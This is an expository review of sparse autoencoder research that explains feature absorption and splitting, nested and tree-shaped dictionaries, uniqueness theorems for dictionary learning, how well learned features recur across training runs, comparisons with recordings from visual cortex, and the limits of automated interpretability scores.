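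*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a simpler case in Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. One dictionary had separate latents for tokens starting with a capital L and tokens starting with a lowercase l. To detect such splits automatically, the researchers trained a classifier on the k most useful latents for a letter, then on k + 1. If the extra latent raised the F1 score by more than 0.03, they counted it as part of the same split.

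They don't consider this kind of splitting a serious problem, because both parts are easy to find. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) are more concerned in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. If a dictionary has elements for commas, full stops and question marks but none for punctuation in general, it lacks a concept that the language model may use as a single variable. The direction for punctuation is present only as a component of each narrower element.

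### A general latent with gaps

In feature absorption, the general latent remains but does not activate on cases that a more specific latent now represents. Chanin and colleagues examined a latent from layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B that seemed to detect tokens starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It did not activate on "short", which had its own latent.

Chanin and colleagues trained a linear probe to detect the first letter, to find out where the information about the S had gone. The element for "short" had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe's direction for S, about a fifth of the general latent's. But its coefficient was about five times the general latent's usual one, so it contributed about as much along that direction. The researchers then had the model name the first letter of "short" and removed one latent's contribution at a time. Removing the "short" latent had by far the largest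 effect on the answer. The effect disappeared when they removed only the part of its element that was perpendicular to the S direction.

Absorption can appear when only the dictionary size changes. Bussmann and colleagues trained dictionaries on the activations of a small language model trained on children's stories. With 300 latents, one latent was active on "she", "her", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". With 1,000 latents, its counterpart did not activate on "Lily" and "Sue", because each name now had its own latent.

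Chanin and colleagues measure the absorption rate as a share of the tokens whose first letter the probe identifies correctly. A token counts as absorbed if

- all the latents for its first letter are silent, and
- one other latent, whose element points at least slightly along the probe's direction, affects the model's answer far more than any other latent does.

They found absorption in every one of the hundreds of autoencoders they tested, and the rate was higher for larger and sparser dictionaries. Bussmann and colleagues later reported a rate of 0.49 for a BatchTopK autoencoder with 65,536 latents, about 40 of them active per token. The measure probably underestimates absorption, because it doesn't count cases in which the general latent is only weakened or in which several latents together replace it. It also covers only spelling, so rates may differ for other kinds of concept.

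Changing the sparsity does not solve the problem. The first-letter latents missed many of their tokens when few latents could be active, and responded to too many wrong tokens when many could.

### Why absorption lowers the loss

Suppose "dog" and "labrador" are perpendicular directions of length 1. Out of 100 tokens, 80 contain only "dog" and 20 contain both, since every labrador is a dog. A dictionary with two elements can reconstruct every token exactly in two ways. It can have one latent for each feature, or it can have a "dog" latent that is inactive on labradors and a second latent that combines both directions, (dog + labrador)/√2.

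| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| 80 tokens with "dog" only | 80 × 1 = 80 | 80 × 1 = 80 |
| 20 tokens with both | 20 × (1 + 1) = 40 | 20 × 1.41 = 28 |
| Sum of coefficients | 120 | 108 |

Absorption lowers the loss without adding elements. It reduces the number of non-zero coefficients from 120 to 100, so it also lowers the loss in methods that penalize the number of active latents.

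Chanin and colleagues prove that every intermediate step also lowers the penalty. Let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. On labrador tokens the "dog" coefficient is 1 − δ, and the second element is labrador + δ × dog. The two changes cancel, so the reconstruction remains exact. If a share p₁₁ of tokens contains both features and a share p₁₀ contains only "dog", the average sum of coefficients is

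p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

This total falls steadily as δ increases. In the example, it falls from 120 to 100 per 100 tokens if the second element can grow longer than 1, as the proof allows. If its length is fixed at 1, a labrador token contributes (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which falls from 2 to 1.41. The total then falls only to 108, but the conclusion still holds.

The proof assumes fixed feature strengths and a strict hierarchy, so Chanin and colleagues also trained small autoencoders on artificial data. When they let the parent feature's strength vary, its latent sometimes stayed active when the child was present. With both features at strength 1, the parent's latent had a value of 0.22, and it reached zero when the parent's strength fell to 0.75. In another run, where the child occurred without its parent 5% of the time, the parent's latent had a value of 0.67 when both were present and 1 when the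 parent was alone. Absorption can therefore be partial, and it does not require a strict hierarchy.

### Which latents can coexist

One of Dorrell's conditions for an optimal dictionary concerns pairs of latents. For two latents i and j, consider only the data points on which latent i is silent. Let "smallest" and "largest" be the extreme values of latent j on those points, and let "mean" be its average over all the data. If latent j is silent on at least one data point, the angle θ between the two elements must satisfy

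1 − largest/mean ≤ cos θ ≤ 1 − smallest/mean

Suppose one latent detects French and another detects cooking, and the two are independent. The cooking latent has strength 1 on 10% of tokens and 0 on the rest, so its mean is 0.1. It takes both values on tokens that are not French, so the limits are −9 and 1. These limits allow every angle, and the two latents can coexist.

If latent i is "dog" and latent j is "labrador", however, "labrador" is zero whenever "dog" is inactive, so both limits equal 1. The two elements would then have to point in the same direction, making them the same element. An optimal dictionary therefore contains no latent that is active only when another one is.

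A small change to the dictionary shows why:

1. Lower the "dog" coefficient by a small amount δ on every labrador token, which saves δ on each.
2. Add δ times the "dog" element to the "labrador" element, so that the reconstruction stays exact.
3. Rescale the "labrador" element to length 1. Its coefficient rises by about δ cos θ.

The net saving per labrador token is δ(1 − cos θ), which is positive unless the elements already coincide. The change works because the "dog" coefficient is above zero on every labrador token. A labrador token without "dog" would need a negative "dog" coefficient to be reconstructed exactly, but the model's coefficients cannot be negative. Such exceptions hinder absorption, but it can still occur, as Chanin and colleagues' 5% experiment shows.

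Absorption satisfies Dorrell's condition by turning a hierarchy into mutually exclusive categories. After absorption, the "dog" latent means "dog, but not labrador", so the "dog" and "labrador" latents are each sometimes active without the other. Dorrell therefore treats absorption as a form of splitting in which one of the narrower latents covers whatever the others don't.

Dorrell tested the condition on an autoencoder for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. On the kind of web text used for training, no pair violated it among 3,700 sufficiently active latents, or about 14 million ordered pairs. Sampled sets of up to 100 latents also satisfied a stricter joint version of the condition. There were no violating pairs on English Wikipedia either, but there were some on French and German Wikipedia, on computer code, and in activations from other layers. For example, on French Wikipedia, a latent for French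 loan words was active every time a latent for words like "as" was active.

Passing the test supports the theory only modestly. The condition depends on extreme values, so a single token on which the narrower latent is active alone can satisfy it. The failures on unfamiliar text show that the test can detect a hierarchy. But the absence of parent and child latents is weak evidence about GPT-2, because the loss would remove such pairs even if the model stored both features.

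### One element per data point

Under Dorrell's condition, independent features can have separate latents, but adding elements can still lower the loss. If "red" and "triangle" are perpendicular directions of length 1, a token with both has an L1 penalty of 2 with separate latents, but 1.41 with a third element for "red triangle". Bussmann and colleagues call this feature composition. Unlike absorption, it requires a spare element.

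The same calculation applies to any data point with two or more active elements. A single element pointing at the point's reconstruction can replace them, with a coefficient equal to the reconstruction's length. This is less than the sum of the coefficients it replaces, unless the original elements all point the same way. Dorrell concludes that with unlimited elements, an optimal dictionary can give every data point its own element. Points on the same ray (a straight line outward from the offset b) can share one, and points close enough to b need none.

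The number of useful elements therefore depends on the number of rays. The dog example has two rays, one for tokens with "dog" only and one for tokens with both. Absorption already gives each ray an element, so a third element would not help. Dorrell also fitted 30 elements to cross-shaped artificial data, and only four became active, one per arm. On the circle, every angle is a separate ray, so adding elements always divides the circle more finely.

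Real activations are closer to the circle in this respect. If the strengths of "dog" and "labrador" vary from token to token, the activations of tokens with both spread over a range of directions instead of lying along one ray. Further splitting then lowers the loss even within a simple hierarchy. Existing dictionaries are far from the limit, since they have many fewer elements than there are training activations.

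### Whether any size is the right one

Splitting may continue indefinitely, and Leask and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that no dictionary size matches the features the network actually has. According to Bussmann and colleagues, Leask's group found that when a dictionary doubles in size, only a third of the latents in the larger one represent new concepts. The rest describe concepts similar to those in the smaller dictionary, but more sparsely. Going from 3,000 to 6,000 latents would thus add about 2,000 new concepts, while the other 4,000 latents would cover what the original 3,000 had covered.

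A larger dictionary includes some of the concepts that a small one misses, but it also changes the boundaries of those the small one already had. Individual elements may not be basic units. Chanin and colleagues describe an experiment in which a second sparse autoencoder was trained on the elements of the first. The second autoencoder broke the element for "Einstein" into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

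These results show that the usual training objective does not identify a definite set of features by its size, though the network may still have one. Researchers often respond by training dictionaries of several sizes and comparing them, which Bussmann and colleagues consider too resource-intensive.

### Nested dictionaries

A Matryoshka autoencoder combines several sizes in one dictionary by nesting groups of latents. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues used groups of the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720 latents, plus the full set of 65,536. The training loss adds up the squared errors of all five reconstructions.

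In the dog example, suppose the "dog" latent is in the first group and the "labrador" latent is in a later one. On a labrador token, the first group's squared error is 1 if "dog" is active and 2 if it is silent, so absorption now increases the error of the first reconstruction. This protection depends on the parent being in an earlier group than the child, because a parent and child in the same group take part in the same reconstructions.

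| About 40 active latents per token | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Matryoshka dictionaries greatly reduce absorption with only a small loss in reconstruction. Bussmann and colleagues also found that most of their quality measures held steady or improved as Matryoshka dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, while other designs often got worse. On the children's stories, a Matryoshka dictionary of 25,000 latents kept a general latent that covered female words without gaps, alongside separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue". Training took about 50% longer.

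### Dictionaries shaped like trees

Matryoshka training favours general latents but does not record which specific latents belong to which general one. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds these links into the autoencoder. Each latent below the top level has a parent and can be active only when its parent is. Training periodically moves dead latents to parents that are often active or whose tokens the autoencoder reconstructs poorly.

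On GPT-2 small, with 24,000 latents, Tree SAE had splitting and absorption scores close to those of Matryoshka autoencoders and reconstructed the activations better. MP-SAE, the matching pursuit autoencoder, reconstructed them best. It had succeeded on artificial hierarchies, but in this test it did worse than an ordinary TopK autoencoder on both splitting and absorption. Tree SAE's main weakness is its large number of dead latents, which Cao and colleagues attribute to its rigid structure.

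The tree produces latents that are active only when another latent is, a pattern that Dorrell's condition excludes from an optimal ordinary dictionary. The architecture imposes this pattern, so the pattern alone is not evidence that the language model organizes its features this way. Cao and colleagues make a similar point about existing methods for finding parent and child latents. One of their latents was active on expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning". It was also weakly active whenever another latent responded to words like "Republican" and "Democrat", so a method based only on activity classified the politics latent as a child of the time latent.

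They therefore also require both elements to point along the direction of a linear probe trained to detect when the child is active. The politics latent fails this test as a child of the time latent, while two latents for more specific expressions of time pass. By this standard, Tree SAE had substantially more genuine pairs than the other autoencoders, though some of its pairs still failed.

### Continuous variation and hierarchy

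Splitting and the finer coverage of edges both lower the loss because an added element aligns more closely with some of the data, which reduces the sum of coefficients. They differ because edges vary continuously, occurring at every angle between 40° and 50°, while punctuation marks are discrete, with none halfway between a comma and a full stop.

The angles between elements should reflect this. On the circle, neighbouring elements have a cosine of 0.71 when K = 8 and 0.995 when K = 64, so they become more alike as the dictionary grows. Suppose instead that "labrador" and "poodle" are separate latents whose elements each combine the direction for "dog" with an equally strong direction of their own. If all three directions are perpendicular, the two elements have a cosine of 0.5, and adding latents for other breeds does not change it. The breeds also have no order, whereas the elements on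 the circle form a ring. Real features vary in strength and their directions overlap, but one could check how these cosines change across a series of dictionary sizes.

Language models also contain continuous features, such as the circle of weekdays in Mistral 7B. Shi and colleagues mention another model that represents a count of characters along a curve, and note that approximating such a curve more closely may take more elements. Splitting a curve among more elements in this way is the same as tiling edges.

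The remedy for a hierarchy is a general latent that stays active alongside the specific ones, which nested and tree-shaped dictionaries provide. For a continuous feature, it is more useful to describe the whole circle or curve and give the position along it. Bergstra and colleagues could do this for edges because they knew how to shift and rotate an image. For most language model features, nobody knows the corresponding transformation.

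An inactive element also means different things in the two cases. If a dictionary for images has an edge element at 40° and gains one at 45°, the first becomes less active on edges near 45°. Vision researchers expect this competition, and no information is lost, because the two coefficients together still indicate the angle. In a dictionary for network activations, a latent for words starting with S that does not activate on "short" misleads anyone who uses it as a detector.

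Counting how often latents are active together does not reliably separate the two cases. Cao and colleagues found that latents with the same parent were active together less than 3% of the time on average, and took this as a sign that the latents represent different aspects of the parent. But if each arrow on the circle uses the two nearest of 64 elements, each element shares half of its active cases with each of its two neighbours and none with the other 61. The average is then only 1.6%.

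## Whether a second fit finds the same dictionary

Dictionaries of different sizes divide the data differently, and dictionaries of the same size can too. Training starts from random values, so a researcher can repeat it on the same data with new starting values and compare the elements of the two resulting dictionaries.

### When the data determine the dictionary

Reordering a dictionary's elements, or doubling an element and halving its coefficients, leaves every reconstruction the same. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) gives conditions under which these are the only changes possible.

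If each data point uses only one of the elements from the earlier example, d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), the data lie on three lines through the origin. A dictionary that reproduces them with one coefficient per point must have an element along each line, so the data determine the dictionary. If each data point may use two elements, the data can lie anywhere in the plane. Any two elements pointing along different lines then describe every point exactly, so the data give no reason to prefer the original three.

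In three dimensions, data points that each combine two dictionary elements can determine the directions of three elements that don't share a plane. Each of the three pairs of elements spans a different plane. Any two data points lie in some plane through the origin, but if a third lies in the same plane, all three almost certainly use the same pair, so three points per pair are enough to identify the planes. The plane of d₁ and d₂ meets the plane of d₁ and d₃ only along d₁, which fixes the direction of d₁. The same argument fixes the directions of d₂ and d₃.

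Hillar and Sommer prove the general case for m elements under these conditions:

- Every data point is an exact sum of at most k elements.
- No two different codes with at most k non-zero coefficients give the same data point. This is the spark condition, and the plane example violates it because 3d₁ + 4d₂ and 5d₃ are the same point.
- Every set of k elements occurs in at least k + 1 data points, with randomly varying coefficients.
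- The second dictionary also has m elements and reproduces every data point exactly with at most k of them.

The second dictionary is then the same as the first, up to order and scale. With 20 elements and two active at a time, there are 190 possible pairs, and three data points per pair, or 570 in total, are enough. For 16,384 elements with 64 active, a typical size for a sparse autoencoder, the corresponding total is about 10¹⁸², far more than the 10⁹ activations such an autoencoder might train on. Hillar and Sommer note that dictionary learning has succeeded in computer experiments with less data than their theorems require.

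Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) relax several of these conditions in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*. If the data contain a little noise, the error in the recovered elements is proportional to the noise. The data don't have to include every combination of elements, and the fitted dictionary can be somewhat larger than the true one. If there are 100 true elements, each occurring in three combinations, and the researcher fits 110, the theorem still guarantees that at least 80 of the originals are recovered. It can still require an enormous amount of data.

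### Which conditions one can check

| Condition | On natural images | On network activations |
|---|---|---|
| Data are sums from a fixed list of elements | partly false, since surfaces hide one another and edges vary continuously | unknown, because nobody has the list |
| Different sparse codes give different data points | no practical test for large dictionaries | no practical test for large dictionaries |
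| The necessary combinations occur often enough | unknown without the true elements | unknown without the true elements |
| The fitted dictionary reproduces the data | yes, from the reconstruction error | yes, from the reconstruction error |

Checking the spark condition exactly is computationally intractable in general. An easier test uses μ, the largest absolute cosine between any two elements. The condition holds whenever 2k < 1 + 1/μ, though it may also hold when this inequality fails. Neighbouring edge elements overlap strongly, and at μ = 0.5 the test can confirm the condition for only one active element. With 16,384 elements in 768 dimensions, μ is at least about 0.035 however the elements are arranged, so the test can never confirm the condition for more than 14 active elements.

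Hillar and Sommer describe an indirect test on photographs. Researchers used a random matrix to compress patches of 16 × 16 pixels to half as many numbers, then fitted a dictionary to the compressed data. The dictionary's elements looked like noise, but correlating each coefficient with the original patches recovered the striped edge patterns of an ordinary fit, so the codes had kept much the same structure.

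Mutually exclusive categories such as "mammal" and "fish" satisfy Dorrell's conditions for an optimal dictionary at any angle between their directions, if at least half the tokens belong to none of the categories. Training tends to stay at a local optimum once it reaches one, and another run may settle in a different one. The uniqueness theorems do not rule this out, because they assume a dictionary that fits and do not guarantee that training will find one.

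### Matching populations and matching elements

Vision researchers can accept a lot of variation between runs because the theory of V1 concerns how elements are distributed over positions, angles and sizes. They compare this distribution with that of a population of recorded cells. Suppose one run produces eight elements evenly spaced around the circle, and a second produces eight that lie halfway between them. No element recurs exactly, but the runs agree on the distribution because both dictionaries cover the angles equally well. Garfinkle and Hillar note that Gabor-like elements appear with many algorithms and many sets of photographs. The theory requires little more than this agreement on the kind of element.

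Interpretability researchers name individual latents. If one run has a latent for sycophancy and the next has none, it is unclear whether the name describes the language model or only the first run. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should routinely measure consistency between runs. Their score pairs the elements of two dictionaries and averages the similarity of the pairs. TopK autoencoders trained on language model activations reached 0.80. That average could mean that every pair is fairly similar, or that three quarters of the pairs are identical and the rest have a similarity of 0.2.

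### Two runs on the same data

Braun and colleagues had earlier found that their training runs were robust to a change of seed, the number that determines a run's random choices, but they compared only two seeds.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared individual latents from two TopK autoencoders, each with 32,768 latents, trained on one MLP of Pythia 160M, a small language model. The training runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. An algorithm then paired each latent of one autoencoder with exactly one latent of the other, choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine, once for the encoder weights and once for the elements. Paulo and Belrose counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7.

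Two runs on Pythia shared only 42% of their latents. For dictionaries of 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. When the number of Pythia runs was increased to nine, about 35% of the latents in an average run had no match in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same independent 42% chance of a match in each run, only about 1% would miss all eight. Latents must therefore differ widely in how often they recur, from almost every run to almost none.

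Shared latents tended to be active more often, and language models described them more accurately. But many latents without a match, which Paulo and Belrose call orphans, also had good descriptions, so a good description doesn't guarantee that a latent will recur in another run. One orphan responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865 out of 1, but its cosine similarity with its partner in the other run was only 0.10.

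Longer training increased the overlap, and allowing more active latents reduced it. Paulo and Belrose take the reduction as evidence that absorption is not the main cause of the differences between fits, since absorption gets worse when fewer latents are active. The reduction is also consistent with the uniqueness theorems, because the spark condition becomes harder to meet as k, the number of active latents, grows.

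Autoencoders that use ReLU with the L1 penalty agreed more between fits than TopK ones. Agreement also depends on dictionary size. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), it fell from 92% with 512 latents to 55% with 32,768. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports 93% with 15 latents.

### Unstable elements in a reproducible subspace

Two runs with different elements may still describe the same part of activation space. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues tested this in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) with 96 TopK autoencoders trained on the same activations from layer 7 of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 latents, with 64 active per token. For every latent in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained an element with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7.

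The average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This is well above 42%, but the rule ignores encoder weights, and the dictionaries were half as large and were trained on a different model's activations. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. They found that 52.2% were stable, 9.8% were unstable, and 38% were in between. Training on ten times as many tokens reduced the unstable share only to about 8%.

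Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Unstable latents also responded more often to a token's spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their descriptions and in 11.3% of those for stable latents. Removing unstable latents damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents to make up for their lower activity.

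Gerasimov and colleagues estimated that the unstable elements effectively fill 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. The most important directions among one run's unstable elements also accounted well for the unstable elements of other runs. A classifier trained to pick out unstable elements in one dictionary worked almost as well on another.

This subspace still has 460 dimensions, so a random direction would have about 60% of its squared length inside it. Some overlap between runs is therefore expected by chance. Comparing only a few leading directions is more convincing because chance overlap is then low.

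A subspace can recur across fits even when its elements don't. Gerasimov and colleagues showed this with artificial data in 32 dimensions, generated from 100 features with eight active at a time. Eighty features had generic directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. Autoencoders recovered the first 80 almost perfectly in every run, but elements for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Each run found the plane but represented it with different directions. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so these 20 features violate the spark condition, as d₁, d₂ and d₃ do.

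Language models have features that share a plane, such as the days of the week, which lie on a circle. But Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not prove that every unstable latent arises this way. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also relates stability to how nearby elements are arranged.

With the same procedure, a far smaller share of latents was stable across runs in a GPT-2 with random weights than in the trained network. Language models could still describe many of the random network's latents accurately, so agreement between runs distinguishes the two networks in a case where the descriptions would not.

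### Making the runs agree

The choice of autoencoder changes stability considerably, as these results for the same layer of GPT-2 show.

| Autoencoder | Active latents | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

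The L1 penalty gives the most stable dictionary but reconstructs less accurately at similar sparsity. JumpReLU matches the best TopK reconstruction with a third as many unstable latents, but it uses more active latents.

*Archetypal SAE* (2025) restricts the dictionary elements by anchoring each one to archetypes, which are representative points computed from the data. This prevents an element from pointing in a direction far from any real activation. On image models, a relaxed version with TopK found separate concepts for a rabbit's ears, face, body and paws, a finer division than ordinary TopK produced. Other methods give the latents a fixed order of importance or train on text generated by the language model itself.

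Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled the elements of many runs, removed near-duplicates and kept the 16,384 most likely to reappear. After brief further training, the new dictionary explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one and contained far fewer unstable latents. Some elements became less stable during that training, which suggests that unstable directions are useful for reconstruction. The method also requires training several autoencoders first.

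Agreement between fits is a poor target on its own, because a method that always returned the same preset dictionary would achieve it perfectly. Sharing a seed can also raise agreement. Paulo and Belrose learned from Gemma Scope's developers that every autoencoder in the collection started from the same seed, so matches between layers may partly reflect the shared starting weights.

### What disagreement leaves open

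Low overlap between fits is strong evidence that one dictionary is not the complete list of a network's features. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way of dividing up activation space. They attribute the disagreement between fits to the many local optima of the loss. Dorrell proves that every local optimum is also a global one, but the proof requires a dictionary of N(N + 1)/2 elements for N data points, or about 5 × 10¹⁷ for a billion activations.

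The network could still have a definite list of features. If the list is much longer than the dictionary, two runs can each find real features and overlap only partly. This would explain the figures from nine runs only if there are many features that any one run is unlikely to find, which is plausible for rare features. Training larger dictionaries would not settle the question, because they also split features, and that alone may make the new latents differ between runs.

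When latents share a reproducible subspace, naming the subspace may be better than naming the individual latents. Hu and colleagues use this case to argue that the choice of what unit to explain is a hypothesis, which researchers should revise if a different level is more stable. A researcher could then report that GPT-2 has a plane for some group of features, without claiming that any particular axis in it is special.

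A latent that recurs in every run can also be misleading, because all the runs minimize the same loss. For example, absorption might cause a latent for words starting with S to miss "short" in every run.

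## How each field judges a learned dictionary

A low loss and agreement between runs both depend on the fitting procedure, so neither is an independent check on a dictionary. Vision researchers can check a dictionary against recordings from cells in V1, which physiologists made without using any dictionary. Nobody has a similar record of a language model's features. Interpretability researchers mostly test whether a latent has a description in words that predicts when it is active.

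### Recording and fitting a receptive field

Physiologists can map a receptive field by reverse correlation. They show an animal a rapid series of random images while an electrode records from one cell, then average the images that appeared just before each spike. The average is about zero at pixels that don't affect the cell.

Suppose each image has two pixels, each either bright (+1) or dark (−1), and all four combinations appear equally often. The cell fires 20 times after (+1, −1), 10 times after (+1, +1), 10 times after (−1, −1) and never after (−1, +1). Averaged over the 40 spikes, the first pixel is (20 + 10 − 10)/40 = 0.5 and the second is (−20 + 10 − 10)/40 = −0.5. The map (0.5, −0.5) shows that the cell fires more when the first pixel is bright and less when the second is bright. Experiments that use only bars or gratings are less neutral because they make cells with round fields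 hard to detect.

A real map has hundreds of pixels, so researchers usually summarize it by fitting a Gabor function, which is a wave of stripes multiplied by a bell-shaped envelope. With u measured across the stripes and v along them, the function is

g(u, v) = A exp(−u²/2σᵤ² − v²/2σᵥ²) cos(2πfu + φ)

Here A is the strength, f is the number of stripe periods per pixel, φ shifts the stripes within the envelope, and σᵤ and σᵥ set the envelope's width and length. A program chooses these five numbers, the field's angle and the coordinates of its centre to minimise the squared difference from the map.

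The fitted numbers give several properties that researchers can compare between cells and models:

- The aspect ratio is σᵥ/σᵤ, the envelope's length divided by its width.
- The shape depends on width and length measured in stripe periods, σᵤf and σᵥf. If both are small, the field is a round blob. If only the length is large, it is a slim edge detector, and if the width is large, it has many stripes.
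- The bandwidth is the range of stripe frequencies to which the field responds at least half as strongly as to its best one. It is about 1.1 octaves (doublings of frequency) when σᵤf is 0.5, and about 0.5 octaves when σᵤf is 1.

### Comparing elements with recorded cells

The dictionary elements in Olshausen and Field's 1996 model resemble simple cells, but Ringach found in 2002 that the elements were too uniform. Some cells recorded in cats and monkeys have round receptive fields, and others have fields with many stripes, while the model produced almost only edge detectors.

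Rehn and Sommer (2006), in *A network that uses few active neurones to code visual input*, traced this to the penalty. They compared the 1996 model with a new one that adds a fixed penalty θ for each active unit, whatever its coefficient. A coefficient a can lower their error term by at most a²/2, so using it can reduce the sum of error and penalty only if |a| is larger than √(2θ). With their θ of 0.31, this limit is about 0.79, and coefficients that would be smaller are nearly always set to zero.

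One study fitted Gabor functions to 302 units from the 1996 model and 447 from a new one, and plotted them with 146 cells from macaque V1. The new model's units covered nearly the same range of widths and lengths as the cells, while the 1996 model's units covered only part of it. On an index of asymmetry from 0 to 1, the cells clustered near both ends. The new model's units formed both clusters, somewhat more strongly than the cells did, while the 1996 model's units lacked the cluster near 0.

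This match is closer than a general resemblance, but it is not purely a prediction, because Rehn and Sommer tried several values of θ for each model and kept the one whose fields best matched the recordings. They also left out units whose fits were unstable because their fields were centred outside the patch. With three units per input dimension, a patch of 16 × 16 pixels would need 768 units, so the plots probably omit a large share of both models.

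Rentzeperis, Calatroni and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1*, compared how sharply units are tuned to orientation. They measured this by circular variance. For a unit with response rₖ to a grating at angle θₖ, it is

V = 1 − |Σ rₖ exp(2iθₖ)| / Σ rₖ

The formula doubles the angles because a grating looks the same after a 180° turn. A unit that responds to only one angle has V = 0, and one that responds equally to all angles has V = 1. If a unit's response is 3 to vertical, 1 to horizontal and 0 to every other angle, the two contributions point in opposite directions, so V = 1 − (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5.

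They trained models with 500 units and four different penalties on 16 × 16 pixel patches, adjusting the settings to give all four the same reconstruction error. With the absolute-value penalty, many units had a low circular variance. With CEL0, a penalty that closely approximates a count of the active units, the values were more evenly spread, as they are in macaques. CEL0 also produced round fields. The absolute-value penalty did so only when set to be as sparse as CEL0, which made its error about three times as large. At that sparsity, it needed about 5,000 units to reconstruct patches as well as CEL0 did with 500.

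Like Rehn and Sommer, Rentzeperis and colleagues conclude that V1 limits the number of active cells rather than their total activity. But they computed each model response as the inner product of the grating and one dictionary element, which leaves out competition between units, and the recorded cells may well compete.

Competition between units can affect how selectively they respond, even when their filters are similar. *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks* describes a linear autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder and a sparse coding network trained on a million image patches. All three learned Gabor-like filters, but the units in the sparse coding network, which compete with each other, responded to a narrower range of orientations than those in the other two.

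In both comparisons with macaques, readers mainly judge by eye whether two sets of points or two curves look alike. Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013) criticize this practice in *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes*, and also point out that fitting a Gabor function to a receptive field gives meaningless numbers if the field isn't shaped like one.

Their alternative compares the maps directly. For each of 250 macaque fields, a program shifts, rotates and resizes every model field to find the best match, and records the squared correlation between the pixels. It then repeats the search with the other 249 macaque fields in place of the model's, to show how good a match one can expect from noisy recordings. The fields of their own sparse coding model matched slightly less well than the other macaque fields did, a statistically significant difference.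 The matching failed completely for a few cells.

Even an excellent match would not show that sparse coding is the only explanation, because independent component analysis, slow feature analysis (which learns outputs that change slowly over time) and other objectives also produce Gabor-like filters.

### Scoring a latent by its description

An automated interpretability score replaces the recorded cell with a language model's judgement. The usual procedure has four steps:

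1. Run the network on a large amount of text and record where the latent is active.
2. Show a language model some snippets in which the latent is strongly active, and ask it to describe what they have in common.
3. Give a language model this description and a set of new snippets, and ask which of them activate the latent.
4. Compare its answers with the recorded activity.

Suppose the test uses 50 active and 50 inactive snippets, and the judge is right about 45 of the active ones and 40 of the inactive ones. The score is (45 + 40)/100 = 85%, compared with 50% for guessing.

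This score can make a vague description look precise, because active snippets are much rarer in real text than in the test. If the latent is active in one snippet out of 1,000, then in a sample of 100,000 the judge would correctly accept 90 of the 100 active snippets and wrongly accept 19,980 of the 99,900 inactive ones, or 20%. Fewer than one in 200 of the snippets it accepted would be active.

Researchers use several versions of the test. In detection, the judge decides whether a snippet activates the latent, as above. In fuzzing, some tokens in the snippets are marked, and the judge decides whether those tokens activate the latent. In simulation, which Bills and colleagues introduced in 2023, the judge predicts how strongly the latent activates at each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

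### The same test on random transformers

If such a test measures what a network has learned, a trained network should do better on it than one that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in five versions.

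| Version | Weights in the layers | Vector for each token |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | trained | trained |
| Randomized except token vectors | random, with the trained weights' mean and variance | trained |
| Fully randomized | random, with the trained weights' mean and variance | random, but fixed |
| Step 0 | as they were before training | as it was before training |
| Control | trained | new random vector at every occurrence |

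For each version, they trained TopK autoencoders on the residual stream at several layers, using 100 million tokens of text. Each dictionary had 64 times as many elements as the activations had dimensions, with 32 latents active per token. Llama 3.1 70B then described 100 random latents from each autoencoder and judged the descriptions by fuzzing.

The trained and random networks scored much closer to each other than to the control. In the largest model, the trained network's scores declined in the later layers. The results were similar with a billion training tokens, and on Pythia 160M with other dictionary sizes and numbers of active latents.

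Explained variance was also broadly similar in the trained and random networks. The share of the loss recovered cannot be used to compare them, because a random network predicts text very badly whether or not its activations are replaced with a reconstruction.

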